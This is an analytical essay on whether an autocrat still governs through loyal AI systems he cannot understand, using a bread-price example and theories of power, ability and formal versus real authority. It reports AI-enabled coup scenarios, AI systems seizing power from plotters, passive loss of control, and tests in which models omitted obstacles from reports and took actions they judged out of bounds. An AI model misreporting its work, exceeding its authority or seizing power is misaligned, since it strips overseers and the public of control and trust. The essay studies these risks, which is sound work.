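# Does a Ruler Still Rule Through AI Systems That Obey Him but That He Cannot Understand?

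## The question and what it assumes

An autocrat is a ruler whose decisions no court, parliament or electorate can overturn. He still needs other people to carry those decisions out, such as soldiers, police officers, tax collectors, clerks and engineers. AI systems might one day do that work in their place. Suppose they carry out his orders loyally, but he cannot understand what they are doing. Whether he still governs, or only holds the title while the systems govern, depends on what it takes to have power, and writers on power disagree about that. Hardly anyone has written about this exact case. The closest arguments concern officials, weapons or citizens, and applying them to a ruler extends them beyond their original subjects.

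### Why rulers have needed people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, begins with the point that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants, and the economy that pays for both needs workers. This dependence spreads power through a society whether or not the constitution does, because each of these people can refuse to do their work.

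Subordinates sometimes refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, where various military commanders disobeyed during a constitutional crisis, and judges that this probably prevented something worse. Officials who would never refuse outright can deliberately work slowly. Even when everyone means to comply, friction in a large bureaucracy limits how much of his will a leader can impose on a country. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many people to cooperate, and that this limits how crazy the project can be.

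Advanced AI might remove the limit. Forethought argues that it would become technically feasible to replace soldiers, civil servants and workers with AI systems loyal to a single person. These systems would be far more capable than today's. They would outdo the best human experts at strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and weapons development, and they would control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual labourers. Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default. It expects pressure to make government and military systems follow the law as well as the leader. In one of its scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during tension with a rival power and train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority.

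Most of this writing is about the danger to everyone except the ruler, which is reasonable, since everyone else stands to lose the most. But it assumes that the state's actions would reflect his will. According to Forethought, a coup leader who replaced all the humans around him, including his closest allies, could "act entirely according to their own will". He would plausibly face no obstacles, since nobody would be left to refuse him, but it is less certain that the state would be carrying out his will. The officials who could refuse him were also the people who could explain to him, in terms another person could follow, what his state was doing.

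Hadshar describes how voters might still have elections while a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what the public hears. A ruler could in principle lose power in the same way. He would then be a *nominal ruler*, one who holds the title and gives the orders while someone or something else decides. In this report, that something else would be the *apparatus*, meaning the AI systems that inform him and administer, police and fight for him.

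### The price of bread

Suppose a ruler orders that a loaf of bread in the capital stay below 10 coins through the winter. His AI systems take 40,000 steps a day to achieve this. They buy grain abroad, reroute trains, set flour quotas for bakeries, lend to some mills but not others, read the messages of merchants suspected of hoarding, and send the police to a few of them. The price stays below 10 coins, but the ruler sees only that price and a one-page summary.

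The AI systems take 40,000 steps a day. At ten seconds a step, the ruler would need more than four and a half days without sleep to read one day's work. A 400-word summary of that work would have one word for every hundred steps. Over a ninety-day winter, the systems take 3.6 million steps.

Rulers haven't seen most of the work done by human administrations either. No king knew about every cart of grain, but a clerk at the granary had sent each one for a reason, and the king could summon the clerk and ask. In the bread example there may be no such person. This difference may matter little if all that counts is that bread is cheap, or it may matter a great deal.

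### What it means for the apparatus to obey

"Obey" could mean several things here. The most useful narrow meaning comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who called it simply "alignment" in 2018 and later *intent alignment*. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he said it means that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". The person whose wishes count is the *principal*, the usual word for anyone an agent, human or artificial, acts for. In the bread example, the principal is the ruler.

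The key word in Christiano's definition is "trying", which he means to cover a system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. He gives the example of an assistant who believes his employer likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because he was trying to do what the employer wanted. An aligned system can likewise misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail outright. Teaching it more about the world or its principal makes it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

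The bread order leaves open how large a loaf is, who bears the loss when flour costs more than bread, and whether the provinces may go short so that the capital does not. The apparatus has to guess what the ruler would want in each case. If it guesses that he does not much care about the provinces, and he does, it is still aligned with him on Christiano's definition.

The ruler may never learn of the guess. On Christiano's account, an aligned system also tries to follow its principal's wishes about when to ask him questions. It weighs how important the decision is to him, how confident it already is, and how annoying he would find the interruption. This is sensible in an assistant, but at 40,000 steps a day it means that the apparatus asks him about almost nothing and chooses for itself what to ask about.

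The definition does not mention what the principal understands, so a ruler who grasped none of the steps could still have a perfectly aligned system. It also places no condition on the principal's character or aims, so the principal can be an autocrat, although Christiano was talking about humanity building AI to help it. Forethought points out that a perfectly aligned AI that loyally serves someone staging a coup is still a catastrophe for the public. Forethought does not draw the consequence for the ruler, which is that engineers could solve the alignment problem completely, to his specification, without settling whether he governs.

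### Not knowing what, and not knowing why

A ruler can fail to understand his apparatus because he does not know what it does, or because he does not know why it does it. In practice these two kinds of ignorance often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Suppose the ruler reads in a summary that his AI systems have closed the two largest mills in the capital. He knows what has happened, but when he asks why, he receives forty pages on flour stocks, credit and crowd behaviour that neither he nor anyone at court can follow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano described a similar predicament that did not involve a ruler. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an argument about physics. The human knows what the AI proposes but cannot understand the argument. He can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or he can refuse because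 he does not understand, and so permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for him.

Now suppose that the apparatus follows a simple rule: buy grain wherever it is cheapest, and seize it from anyone who holds more than a month's supply. The ruler understands the rule and approves of it, and he would understand any single step if he saw it. He knows why the apparatus acts as it does, but he no longer knows what it does. Yesterday the rule emptied the seed store of a village in the north, and he does not know this because it was one step among 40,000 and was left off the page.

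The two kinds of ignorance have different causes and need different remedies. Ignorance of what happens arises because too much happens and the report is too brief. A longer summary or a staff of inspectors would reduce it. Forethought thinks that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can search. Ignorance of reasons comes from their difficulty, so even a complete record of the argument for closing the mills does not help a reader who cannot follow it.

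The line between knowing what the apparatus does and understanding why it does it is not always sharp. Someone who reads in the summary that the apparatus "moved the reserve into six-week flour contracts", but does not see the point of doing so, may not really grasp what it has done. The distinction still matters because some accounts of control require the ruler to know what was done, and others require him to understand the reasons. From here on, an apparatus is *opaque* if the ruler cannot follow what it does or cannot follow why it does it. The apparatus in the bread example is opaque in both ways, since the ruler sees almost none of the steps and could not follow the reasoning behind many of them if he did.

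### The assumption of loyalty

The question also assumes that the apparatus is *faithful*, meaning that it is intent-aligned with the ruler and has no competing aim of its own. The second condition excludes a system that tries to do what the ruler wants because it gets something in return, as a hired manager does, and that would stay loyal only as long as the terms suited it.

This is an assumption and does not describe any existing system. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November instead, was more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's own safety assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra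 and Sol*. In simulated tests run without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported. A ruler who sees one page a day would struggle to notice that a system had exceeded its authority or left obstacles out of its reports.

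The assumption that the systems are faithful is still worth granting, because without it the question is too easy to answer. An apparatus with its own aims would rule whenever those aims conflicted with the ruler's orders. Forethought mentions a case in which plotters stage a coup using AI systems whose disloyalty they have failed to detect. The coup succeeds for a time, but then the systems seize power themselves, and the plotters clearly no longer rule. If the systems are faithful and the ruler still turns out to rule only in name, the explanation must be something other than betrayal, most obviously what he does not know and cannot follow.

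An apparatus can be faithful to the ruler and still fail. In the bread example it succeeds, and the price holds all winter. Does the ruler govern the price of bread?

Four answers are possible, though nobody devised them for a ruler in his position. The first is that power consists in getting the outcomes one wills. By that definition he has power, because he willed a price below 10 coins and the price stayed there. The second is that a ruler must know enough to decide. One who does not keeps only formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority, effective control over the decisions, passes to whoever or whatever does know enough. The third is that he need only be able to step in, by halting the grain trains or switching the apparatus off, even if he never does. The fourth applies the standard of *meaningful human control* from the debate over autonomous weapons. That standard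 concerns how far humans must remain in control of a machine's actions, and one account of it requires at least one human with a proper technical and moral understanding of the machine.

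## The view that power is getting the outcomes one wills

If power is getting the outcomes one wills, the ruler in the bread example has it. Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined power along these lines. *Studying Power*, on the website Who Rules America?, quotes him as calling it the chance of people "to realize their own will" even against the resistance of others. By that definition, people can have power without knowing how their will is carried out.

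### Raising the odds

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a similar idea a mathematical form. He starts with two people who give orders to drivers. One stands on a street corner and "commands" every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed to have made them. The other is a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight on. He orders the drivers to turn, and they do. The policeman has power over them because he gets them to do something they would not otherwise have done.

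Dahl measures A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not act. His example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, the teacher has no power over Jones's reading, at least by asking. If a threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in 100, the teacher's power is 0.98. Power can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

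Dahl had teachers and senators in mind, but his measure also applies to the ruler. Suppose that bread would stay below 10 coins with probability 0.30 without an order from him, because some harvests are good, and with probability 0.95 if he gave one. His power over the price of bread is then 0.65. Suppose also that his father governed through human officials, some of whom dawdled and some of whom took money from the mills, so that the same order raised the probability only from 0.30 to 0.60. The father's power over the price was then 0.30. The son has more than twice his father's power, although he understands almost nothing of how his orders are carried out and his father could summon a clerk and ask. Opacity does not reduce power on this measure. If the AI systems are hard to understand because they are so much better at the work than officials were, then opacity and power increase together.

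The apparatus fits awkwardly into Dahl's scheme. Dahl confines power to relations among people, so the ruler's power has to be over merchants, bakers and mill owners, and the apparatus is something he uses on them. Dahl also distinguishes the base of someone's power, meaning the resources he can exploit, from his means of exploiting them. A president's base includes the jobs he can hand out, and his means include promising a judgeship to a senator. By analogy, the apparatus is the ruler's base and his order is the means. Dahl describes a base as in a sense "inert, passive", but the apparatus makes thousands of choices a day about how it is used.

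Dahl compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A does nothing. In 2008 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the comparison should instead be with A's absence, since someone who merely stands ready to interfere can affect what others do. This correction makes little difference as long as the ruler gives explicit orders, but it matters a great deal if he gives none.

### Control without controlling the machines

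Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach a similar view from the debate about AI. They complain that people who warn of losing control seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, and it can be vague or never put into words. The "foregone conclusion" clause serves the same purpose as the example of the man on the street corner, which is to exclude anyone who merely aims at what was going to happen anyway.

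They do not require people to have direct control over AI systems. They separate the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them, and they care about whether the entity gets what it set out to get. They were writing about individuals, groups and humanity as a whole, but an autocrat does well on their four conditions:

- He must be able to set goals and reset them. He can ask for 10 coins this winter and 12 the next.
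- The system must have a working control loop, which means that it keeps sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The apparatus does all three.
- The system must have "requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The apparatus can respond to a frozen port or a hoarding merchant faster than any ministry could.
- The goals of the system's parts must fit the goals of the whole, and they must also fit one another. Since the apparatus is faithful, its parts all serve the ruler, although the part that buys grain for the capital could still bid against the part that buys it for the army.

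In this scheme the system does the sensing, deciding and intervening, so the ruler can stay outside the loop and only has to supply the goal.

Chin and colleagues also hold that control comes in levels, and that someone can lose it at a lower, less crucial level while keeping it at a higher one. This supports the claim that the ruler still rules, since he has lost control of which mills stay open but still controls the price of bread. But he can't judge how much a decision matters until he hears of it. Emptying one village's seed store may look like a detail of the grain supply, but it leaves the village with nothing to sow.

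### The woman at the safe

Someone might object that a man isn't able to do a thing if he doesn't know how it gets done. Philosophers who write about ability draw a distinction that helps address this objection.

Suppose a woman is standing in front of a locked safe whose combination is three numbers between 0 and 99, which makes a million possibilities. In one sense she can open the safe, because she can dial any combination, including the right one. In another sense she can't, except by luck, because she doesn't know which one is right. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, would say that she has the causal ability to open it but lacks the *epistemic* ability, which depends on what she knows. Peter Morriss, a political philosopher who treats power as a kind of ability, also uses this distinction.

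Logicians have tried to state it exactly. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) uses the expression [i:stit]φ, which means that agent i sees to it that φ is true. Putting a diamond in front, for "it is possible that", gives causal ability:

◇[i:stit]φ

Jan Broersen's proposal for epistemic ability is to insert K, for "i knows that":

◇Kᵢ[i:stit]φ

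In words, it is possible that i knows that she is seeing to it that φ. The woman at the safe satisfies the first formula but not the second. She might dial the right numbers, but she would not know as she dialled them that she was opening the safe. John Horty and Eric Pacuit prefer to attach the knowledge to a type of action. On their account, there must be a type of action, such as dialling 31-7-52, that she knows will guarantee the result.

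Neither version mentions the mechanism. The owner of the safe dials 31-7-52 and the door opens, and she may have no idea what is behind the dial. Nobody would conclude that she is unable to open her own safe. The ruler is in the owner's position. He knows that the words "keep bread below 10 coins" will keep bread below 10 coins. (Strictly, the definitions ask for a guarantee, and his words work 95 times in 100. Few rulers have ever had a power that would pass the strict test.)

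An older analysis gives the same verdict. On the best-known theory of ability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person is able to do whatever she would do if she tried. The owner would open the safe if she tried, and the burglar almost certainly wouldn't. *Abilities* also reports the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able, in the simple sense, to roll a six, but an intentional ability requires some control over what one does. How much control it requires is contentious. Someone who thinks the ruler lacks the ability to keep bread cheap therefore has room to argue, but has to explain what the ruler lacks that the owner of the safe has.

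The best explanation I can find for them is about side effects, and it is only a partial one.

Entering a safe's combination normally opens the door and changes nothing else. The ruler's order for cheap bread keeps the price down, but it also closes two mills, empties a seed store and sends the police to several merchants. He is like the owner of a safe that sometimes sets fire to the neighbour's barn when it opens. She knows how to open the safe, but not how to open it without a fire. Likewise, the ruler has the epistemic ability to get cheap bread, because he knows which words will produce it, but he lacks the epistemic ability to get it by means he would accept.

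### Powerful or lucky

In the examples so far, the ruler has given an order, but a good apparatus might act without one. It could infer from all his speeches that he fears bread riots, and lower the price of bread before he thinks of asking. Bread then stays below 10 coins with probability 0.95 whether or not he gives an order.

The political philosopher Brian Barry wrote an article called "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", and Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote its definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you try. Together they make up a person's success, the overall chance that he gets what he wants when he tries:

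success = luck + decisiveness

When the apparatus waits for the order, the ruler's success of 0.95 consists of 0.30 luck and 0.65 decisiveness. When it guesses, his success is still 0.95, but all of it is luck. Bread is just as cheap, though he no longer makes any difference to its price. Barry distinguishes decisiveness from power, holding that a person has more power the more opposition he can overcome by trying. But a ruler whose trying never changes anything overcomes no opposition, so on this account he is very lucky and has no power over the price of bread.

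Barry's way of thinking works well for countries but less well for the ruler. Lukes and Haglund explain that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. American policy would not change to suit Mexico if Mexico came to want something else. But if the ruler came to want expensive bread, perhaps to punish the capital, a faithful apparatus would make bread expensive.

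Dahl ran into a similar problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence. They judged influence from recorded votes, so a senator who took no position and always guessed how the majority would vote would rank at the top. Dahl calls this senator a chameleon and thinks the ranking would be wrong about him, because by common sense the Senate has power over the chameleon. The guessing apparatus behaves like the chameleon, so by the same common sense the power lies with the ruler whose wishes it guesses. But this is hard to reconcile with another of Dahl's conditions, that A's attempt to use power must come before B's response, because the ruler made no attempt before the apparatus responded and only had a wish.

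Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed Barry's idea, would call the ruler's position "systematic luck". He applies the term to groups, mainly capitalists, that get what they want without acting because of the way society is structured. He considers such a group powerful, rather than merely lucky, only if it can respond when someone challenges its interests. Lukes and Haglund reply that chance alone is not a plausible explanation when outcomes keep matching someone's interests, and that being able to avoid acting can itself be a sign of power. Dowding defends the idea against Barry's criticism in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003). Lukes and Haglund's argument seems stronger in the ruler's case, because engineers built the apparatus to find out what he wants and do it, so chance does not explain why the price of bread matches his wishes.

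Dowding's own definition of power raises a harder problem, because it makes the ruler's power depend on whether the apparatus counts as a resource or an actor. Dowding measures a person's power by how likely he is to get what he wants, if he acts, across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other actors prefer. If the apparatus counts as one of the ruler's resources, it stays loyal in all of these worlds, and he gets his way even where merchants, soldiers and whole provinces have turned against him. If it counts as another actor, its preferences vary too, and in many of these worlds it has no interest in following his orders. Human officials are clearly actors, because they can change their minds. Treating the apparatus as a resource assumes that it is faithful, and most of the ruler's power, on this definition, comes from that assumption.

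### Silence, absence and a different wish

Pettit's baseline reverses the verdict that the ruler is merely lucky, because it compares the outcome with what would happen in his absence rather than his silence. Without a ruler, there would be no wish to guess, so the apparatus would have no reason to hold the price down, and bread would stay below 10 coins with probability 0.30. The difference is again 0.65, although the ruler said nothing.

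But this depends on what "absence" means. If the throne is empty, the probability is 0.30. If it goes to a cousin who also fears bread riots, the probability is 0.95 and the ruler's contribution drops back to zero. It would be strange if his power over bread depended on his cousin's opinions. For an apparatus that guesses, a better comparison is with the same ruler wanting something else. That comparison also makes the chameleon case clear. The table sets out the options, where 0.05 is an assumed figure for a winter in which he wants bread to be expensive.

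| Comparison | Probability of cheap bread in that case | Difference from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| He wants cheap bread and says nothing | 0.95 | 0 |
| There is no ruler | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| His cousin rules and also wants cheap bread | 0.95 | 0 |
| He wants expensive bread | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The last row implies that a baby can have power over an airport, which is hard to believe. Suppose the king is a baby, and the apparatus closes the airport because the noise makes him cry. If he had liked the noise, the airport would have stayed open. The baby lacks epistemic ability because he does not know that his crying closes airports, whereas the adult ruler knows that what he wishes for tends to happen. The strongest version of the view therefore requires both that outcomes vary with the ruler's will and that he knows they do. An opaque apparatus can satisfy both conditions. The case for saying that the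 ruler has power then depends entirely on his wishes, so it matters how he came to have them.

### Results he would have refused

Because its seed store was seized, the village in the north has nothing to sow in the spring. The ruler never wanted a famine there, and he would have stopped the seizure if anyone had told him about the seed store. Did he get the outcome he willed?

The ruler certainly affected the village. Lukes and Haglund ask whether a person's power is "confined to the range of one's knowledge and foresight", and suggest that it isn't, since investors exercise power when their decisions put people they have never heard of out of work. Dahl's measure does not depend on intentions either, and the ruler's order did make it more likely that the village would lose its seed. But Weber and Barry tie power to what the powerful person wants, and the ruler didn't want this. He can have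 enormous effects on his country without getting the outcomes he wants.

Chin and colleagues define a goal as a set of desired states of the world, which makes the problem more precise. "Bread below 10 coins" describes a very large set of possible winters, including some in which the north goes hungry. If the ruler desired all of them, he achieved his goal. If he would have excluded the winters in which the north goes hungry, he did not achieve it, because he got one of those. He cannot tell whether he achieved his goal from the price and a one-page summary.

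Suppose his order produces cheap bread in 95 winters out of 100, but he would accept the methods in only 50 of them. Without his order, bread is cheap in 30 winters, and in 28 of those nothing happens that he would object to, because the harvest was good. His decisiveness over cheap bread is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, but his decisiveness over cheap bread on acceptable terms is only 0.50 − 0.28 = 0.22. He can check the first figure by looking at prices, but to check the second he would need to know about the seed stores.

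Someone who holds the view can answer that these are errors, which can become rarer. A better apparatus would have worked out that he cares about the north and bought the grain elsewhere. As it improved, 50 would rise towards 95, and the ruler would have nearly all the power he appeared to have, still without following the steps. This is a good answer when he is only missing facts. The claim that he would have refused if he had known about the seed store has a clear meaning, because someone could tell him about it and see what he said.

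This answer is much weaker for the closing of the mills. The ruler already knows that they have closed, but he cannot follow the forty pages that argue for it. A ruler who could follow them would have a very different mind, and nobody can ask that man what he would have decided. The actual ruler can still say whether he likes the price of bread, but whether closing the mills was worth it by his own standards depends on what is in the forty pages.

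## The view that a ruler without knowledge rules in name only

Suppose the apparatus asks the ruler to approve the closing of the two largest mills, gives him the forty pages that he cannot follow, and he signs. An old argument about monarchs implies that the decision was really made by whoever wrote the forty pages, and that the ruler only signed it. Niccolò Machiavelli, John Stuart Mill and Max Weber all made similar arguments about advisers and officials, and in 1997 two economists put a related idea into a mathematical model. All of them were writing about people, so applying their arguments to the apparatus extends them.

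### The prince, the Czar and the king of Prussia

In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, on flatterers, Machiavelli advises a prince to choose a few wise men and let them tell him the truth, but only about the things he asks. The prince should question them about everything and then reach his own conclusions. Machiavelli rejects the view that a prince can seem wise merely because he has good advisers, and he calls it an axiom that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice. If such a prince has several advisers, each will think of his own interests, and the prince will not know how to reconcile their advice or see through it. Machiavelli allows one exception, a foolish prince who happens to hand all his affairs to one very prudent man. That prince might be well governed, but not for long, because the prudent man would soon take the state from him.

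In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill objects to the state employing all of a country's ablest people, and his example is Russia. The Czar can send any official to Siberia, but he cannot govern without the officials or against their will. They have a "tacit veto" on every decree, because they can choose not to carry it out. Even a revolution changes little in such a country, because nobody else can do the officials' work and the new ruler has to rely on them.

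In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, Weber compares a political master facing a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master is a people, a parliament, a president or a king. An absolute monarch is in one way worse off, because he depends on his officials for all his information. A constitutional king can control his experts better because he can listen to public criticism of them. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued irate decrees to abolish serfdom, but according to Weber his officials ignored them as the occasional ideas of a dilettante.

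In the bread example, the ruler's apparatus both informs him and governs for him, and he has no parliament to tell him what it has missed. Weber also believed that businessmen know more about their own trade than officials do, because their mistakes cost them money and sometimes the whole firm. The grain merchants may therefore be best able to tell the ruler about a bad winter in the north, but the police have been visiting them, which may make them afraid to speak.

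### Obstruction and ignorance

Machiavelli, Mill and Weber describe two separate problems. The people around a ruler obstruct him, and they know things he does not. In a human bureaucracy, each makes the other worse. Weber describes officials who guard their secrets because a poorly informed parliament is powerless. A ruler who cannot tell a real difficulty from an excuse is easier to obstruct. But a faithful AI system does not obstruct the ruler, so anyone who thinks he rules in name only has to show that his ignorance alone is enough.

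Little of Mill's argument applies once the officials are replaced by AI systems that obey the ruler. Mill's Czar could not govern without his officials or against their will. Obedient systems have no will opposed to the ruler's, though he still can't govern without them. Weber gives a reason to doubt that this dependence matters much. He points out that if being indispensable gave people power, slaves would have held power wherever an economy ran on their labour.

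Machiavelli's exception is the foolish prince with a prudent adviser, whose only fault is that he will soon steal the state. If the adviser never did, the prince could be well governed for the rest of his life, but it doesn't follow that he would be governing. The English translation says the prince "may be well governed" and calls the adviser the "governor", as if the prince had lost his position before anyone took it. This wording may owe something to the translator, but it describes the ruler's situation well.

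Frederick's decrees show most clearly what a ruler's ignorance does even when nobody obstructs him. Suppose his officials had been entirely faithful, but had still known far more than he did about the Prussian countryside. They would have abolished serfdom as he ordered. But they would also have had to decide whether a freed family kept its plot, whether it now paid rent in place of the labour it used to owe, who repaired the cottage, and what the landlord got in return. They would have settled each question as they thought Frederick would want, and he could not have told whether they had settled it well. Without defying him, they would have decided nearly everything in the reform that mattered to a serf.

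The rulers Weber described partly made up for their ignorance by gathering experts into councils, hearing their arguments, and using some experts to keep others in check. A ruler who governs through AI systems could likewise order several of them to criticise one another's plans, but this would help him only if he could follow the criticism.

### A model of the uninformed principal

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) take from Weber the idea that people can control an organisation they do not own because they know more about it than its owners. They add the distinction between formal and real authority, and point out that people often have one without the other. Shareholders have limited control over a company's board. The board may do what the top executives want, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. Even the president of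 a country, they write, has real control over only a few of the decisions the executive branch makes.

Their model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. Together they can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike until someone studies them, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. When the principal studies the projects, she has probability E of learning what every one is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent's probability of learning this is e.

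If the principal finds out, she chooses her best project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent finds out, he proposes the project he likes best, and she accepts. On average his favourite is worth αB to her, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how far their aims agree, and her only alternative is to do nothing. If neither finds out, they do nothing. Studying costs her g(E), which rises ever more steeply as she tries to become certain. Her expected payoff is therefore:

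EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Let the ruler be the principal and the apparatus the agent. Suppose that the best plan for feeding the capital is worth 100 to him, and that nine times in ten the apparatus works out what each plan is worth, so B = 100 and e = 0.9. The table gives his payoff before subtracting the cost of studying. The apparatus is faithful in the first row, and its aims only loosely match his in the second.

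| Agreement (α) | He never understands (E = 0) | He understands one time in ten (E = 0.1) | Gain from understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 91 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 42.4 | 6.4 |

With a faithful apparatus, the ruler loses little by approving plans he doesn't understand. He gets 90 without studying anything, compared with 100 if he understood every plan perfectly. The missing 10 comes entirely from the times when the apparatus has not found the answer either. With the loosely aligned apparatus, he loses 64 of the 100 by doing the same.

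In both rows, the ruler signs a plan he does not understand with probability (1 − E)e, which is 0.9 if he never studies and 0.81 if he understands one time in ten. The formula does not contain α, so he signs just as often whether his apparatus serves him perfectly or badly. The difference between 90 and 36 comes from how well the apparatus serves him, which he may have no way to check.

### Why he stops trying to understand

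In the last column of the table, understanding one plan in ten is worth 6.4 to the badly served ruler and only 1 to the well served one. If either had to give up 3 to study that much, the badly served ruler should study but the well served one should not. In general, Aghion and Tirole find that a little more understanding is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal for each unit of E, which is 64 when α = 0.4 and 10 when α = 1. If a faithful apparatus always found the answer, so that α and e were both 1, the value would be zero and the ruler would have no practical reason to learn anything about how his country works.

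Urgency makes this worse. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who receives a proposal and must decide how long to study it before going ahead. Suppose a grain plan is useful for 60 days, and each day the ruler studies it he has a one in ten chance of fully understanding it. By waiting a day, he loses one day of the plan's benefits, worth α, where a day of the best possible plan is worth 1. If he comes to understand the plan that day, he can switch to the best one for the rest of the period, and the chance of doing so is worth about 0.1 × 60 × (1 − α).

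If α is 0.4, the ruler loses 0.4 and gains 3.6 by delaying, so he should study the plan before signing. If α is 0.9, he loses 0.9 and gains only 0.6, so he should sign at once. If the plan is useful for only five days, he should sign at once even when α is 0.4, because he would lose 0.4 and gain only 0.3 by delaying. Most of the 40,000 steps the apparatus takes each day are even more urgent.

The apparatus has little reason to teach him either. Aghion and Tirole ask when an agent would volunteer information that helps the principal study the projects. An agent who completely shares the principal's aims gains from doing so, because the principal can then choose well when the agent doesn't know the answer. But the gain is proportional to 1 − e, the probability that the agent doesn't know. An apparatus that knew everything would therefore gain nothing by educating the ruler, even if it wanted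 only what he wanted. This assumes that he values understanding only for the better decisions it brings. If he wants to understand his country for its own sake, a faithful apparatus will try to explain it to him.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) found a similar effect among employees. In its model, a principal can leave a decision to a human agent or to an AI system. The AI's choice may fit her aims better, but leaving decisions to it gives the human agent less reason to find out what the options are worth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes such workers as people who "fall asleep at the wheel". In the 2020 model, a principal who wants the human to keep learning is more likely to leave the decision with the human, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

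In the bread example, the ruler himself is the one who falls asleep, and the equivalent remedy would be to choose an apparatus that served him less well. With α at 0.4 instead of 1, he would have more than six times as much to gain from studying. But if he then understood one plan in ten, his payoff would be 42.4, compared with 90 if he had kept the better apparatus and not studied, so he would accept the change only if he cared a great deal about staying awake.

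### What his formal authority is worth

Aghion and Tirole compare this arrangement with one in which the principal gives up the right to decide. The agent then follows his own favourite whenever he has one, and takes the principal's suggestion only when he knows nothing himself. Her payoff becomes:

eαB + (1 − e)EB − g(E)

Suppose again that the ruler understands one plan in ten. If the aims of the apparatus agree only loosely with his (α = 0.4), giving it the right to decide lowers his payoff from 42.4 to 37. His formal authority is worth 5.4 to him because he sometimes catches a bad plan and overrules it. If the apparatus is faithful (α = 1), his payoff is 91 whether or not he gives up the right to decide, so his formal authority is worth nothing to him.

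The ruler could give up his right to decide and the country would go on exactly as before, but this is weaker evidence that he rules in name only than it seems. The right to overrule someone makes a difference only if the two would sometimes choose differently. A brilliant ruler who understood every plan would have chosen the same plans as a faithful apparatus that always found the answer. He too would lose nothing by giving up his right to decide, yet nobody would say that he had ruled in name only.

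Aghion and Tirole's wording allows two readings of who has real authority when a principal understands a proposal and agrees with it. In their introduction, they write that formal authority prevails whenever the principal is informed, whether or not her choice coincides with the agent's proposal, and that the agent has real authority when she is poorly informed and approves what he proposes. When they set out the model, they write that a principal who is informed and overrules a proposal she dislikes has both kinds of authority. "Otherwise" she approves the proposal, and the agent has real authority. "Otherwise" could mean only that she is uninformed, or also cover a principal who is informed and agrees.

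On the broader reading, an informed principal always has real authority, so the brilliant ruler has it over every decision. On the narrower reading, she has it only when she does not simply approve the agent's proposal, so he would have it over none, because a faithful apparatus that always found the answer would always propose the plan he wanted. It is hard to believe that a man who checks a plan, understands it and approves it has lost control of the decision. The broader reading also fits Aghion and Tirole's statement that the structure of information determines real authority. It implies that the ordinary ruler has real authority exactly as often as he understands, and none if he understands nothing, however faithful the apparatus is.

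So ignorance alone is enough to remove real authority as Aghion and Tirole define it. Whether a ruler who loses it keeps only his title depends on whether this kind of authority is what makes someone a ruler.

### The same view about AI

Some recent writing on AI takes a similar view, though it is not about kings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that the International AI Safety Report, a review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. Passive loss of control can happen without any system rebelling. People hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competitors are doing the same, and the decisions then become so complex or opaque that nobody can realistically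 oversee them or step in.

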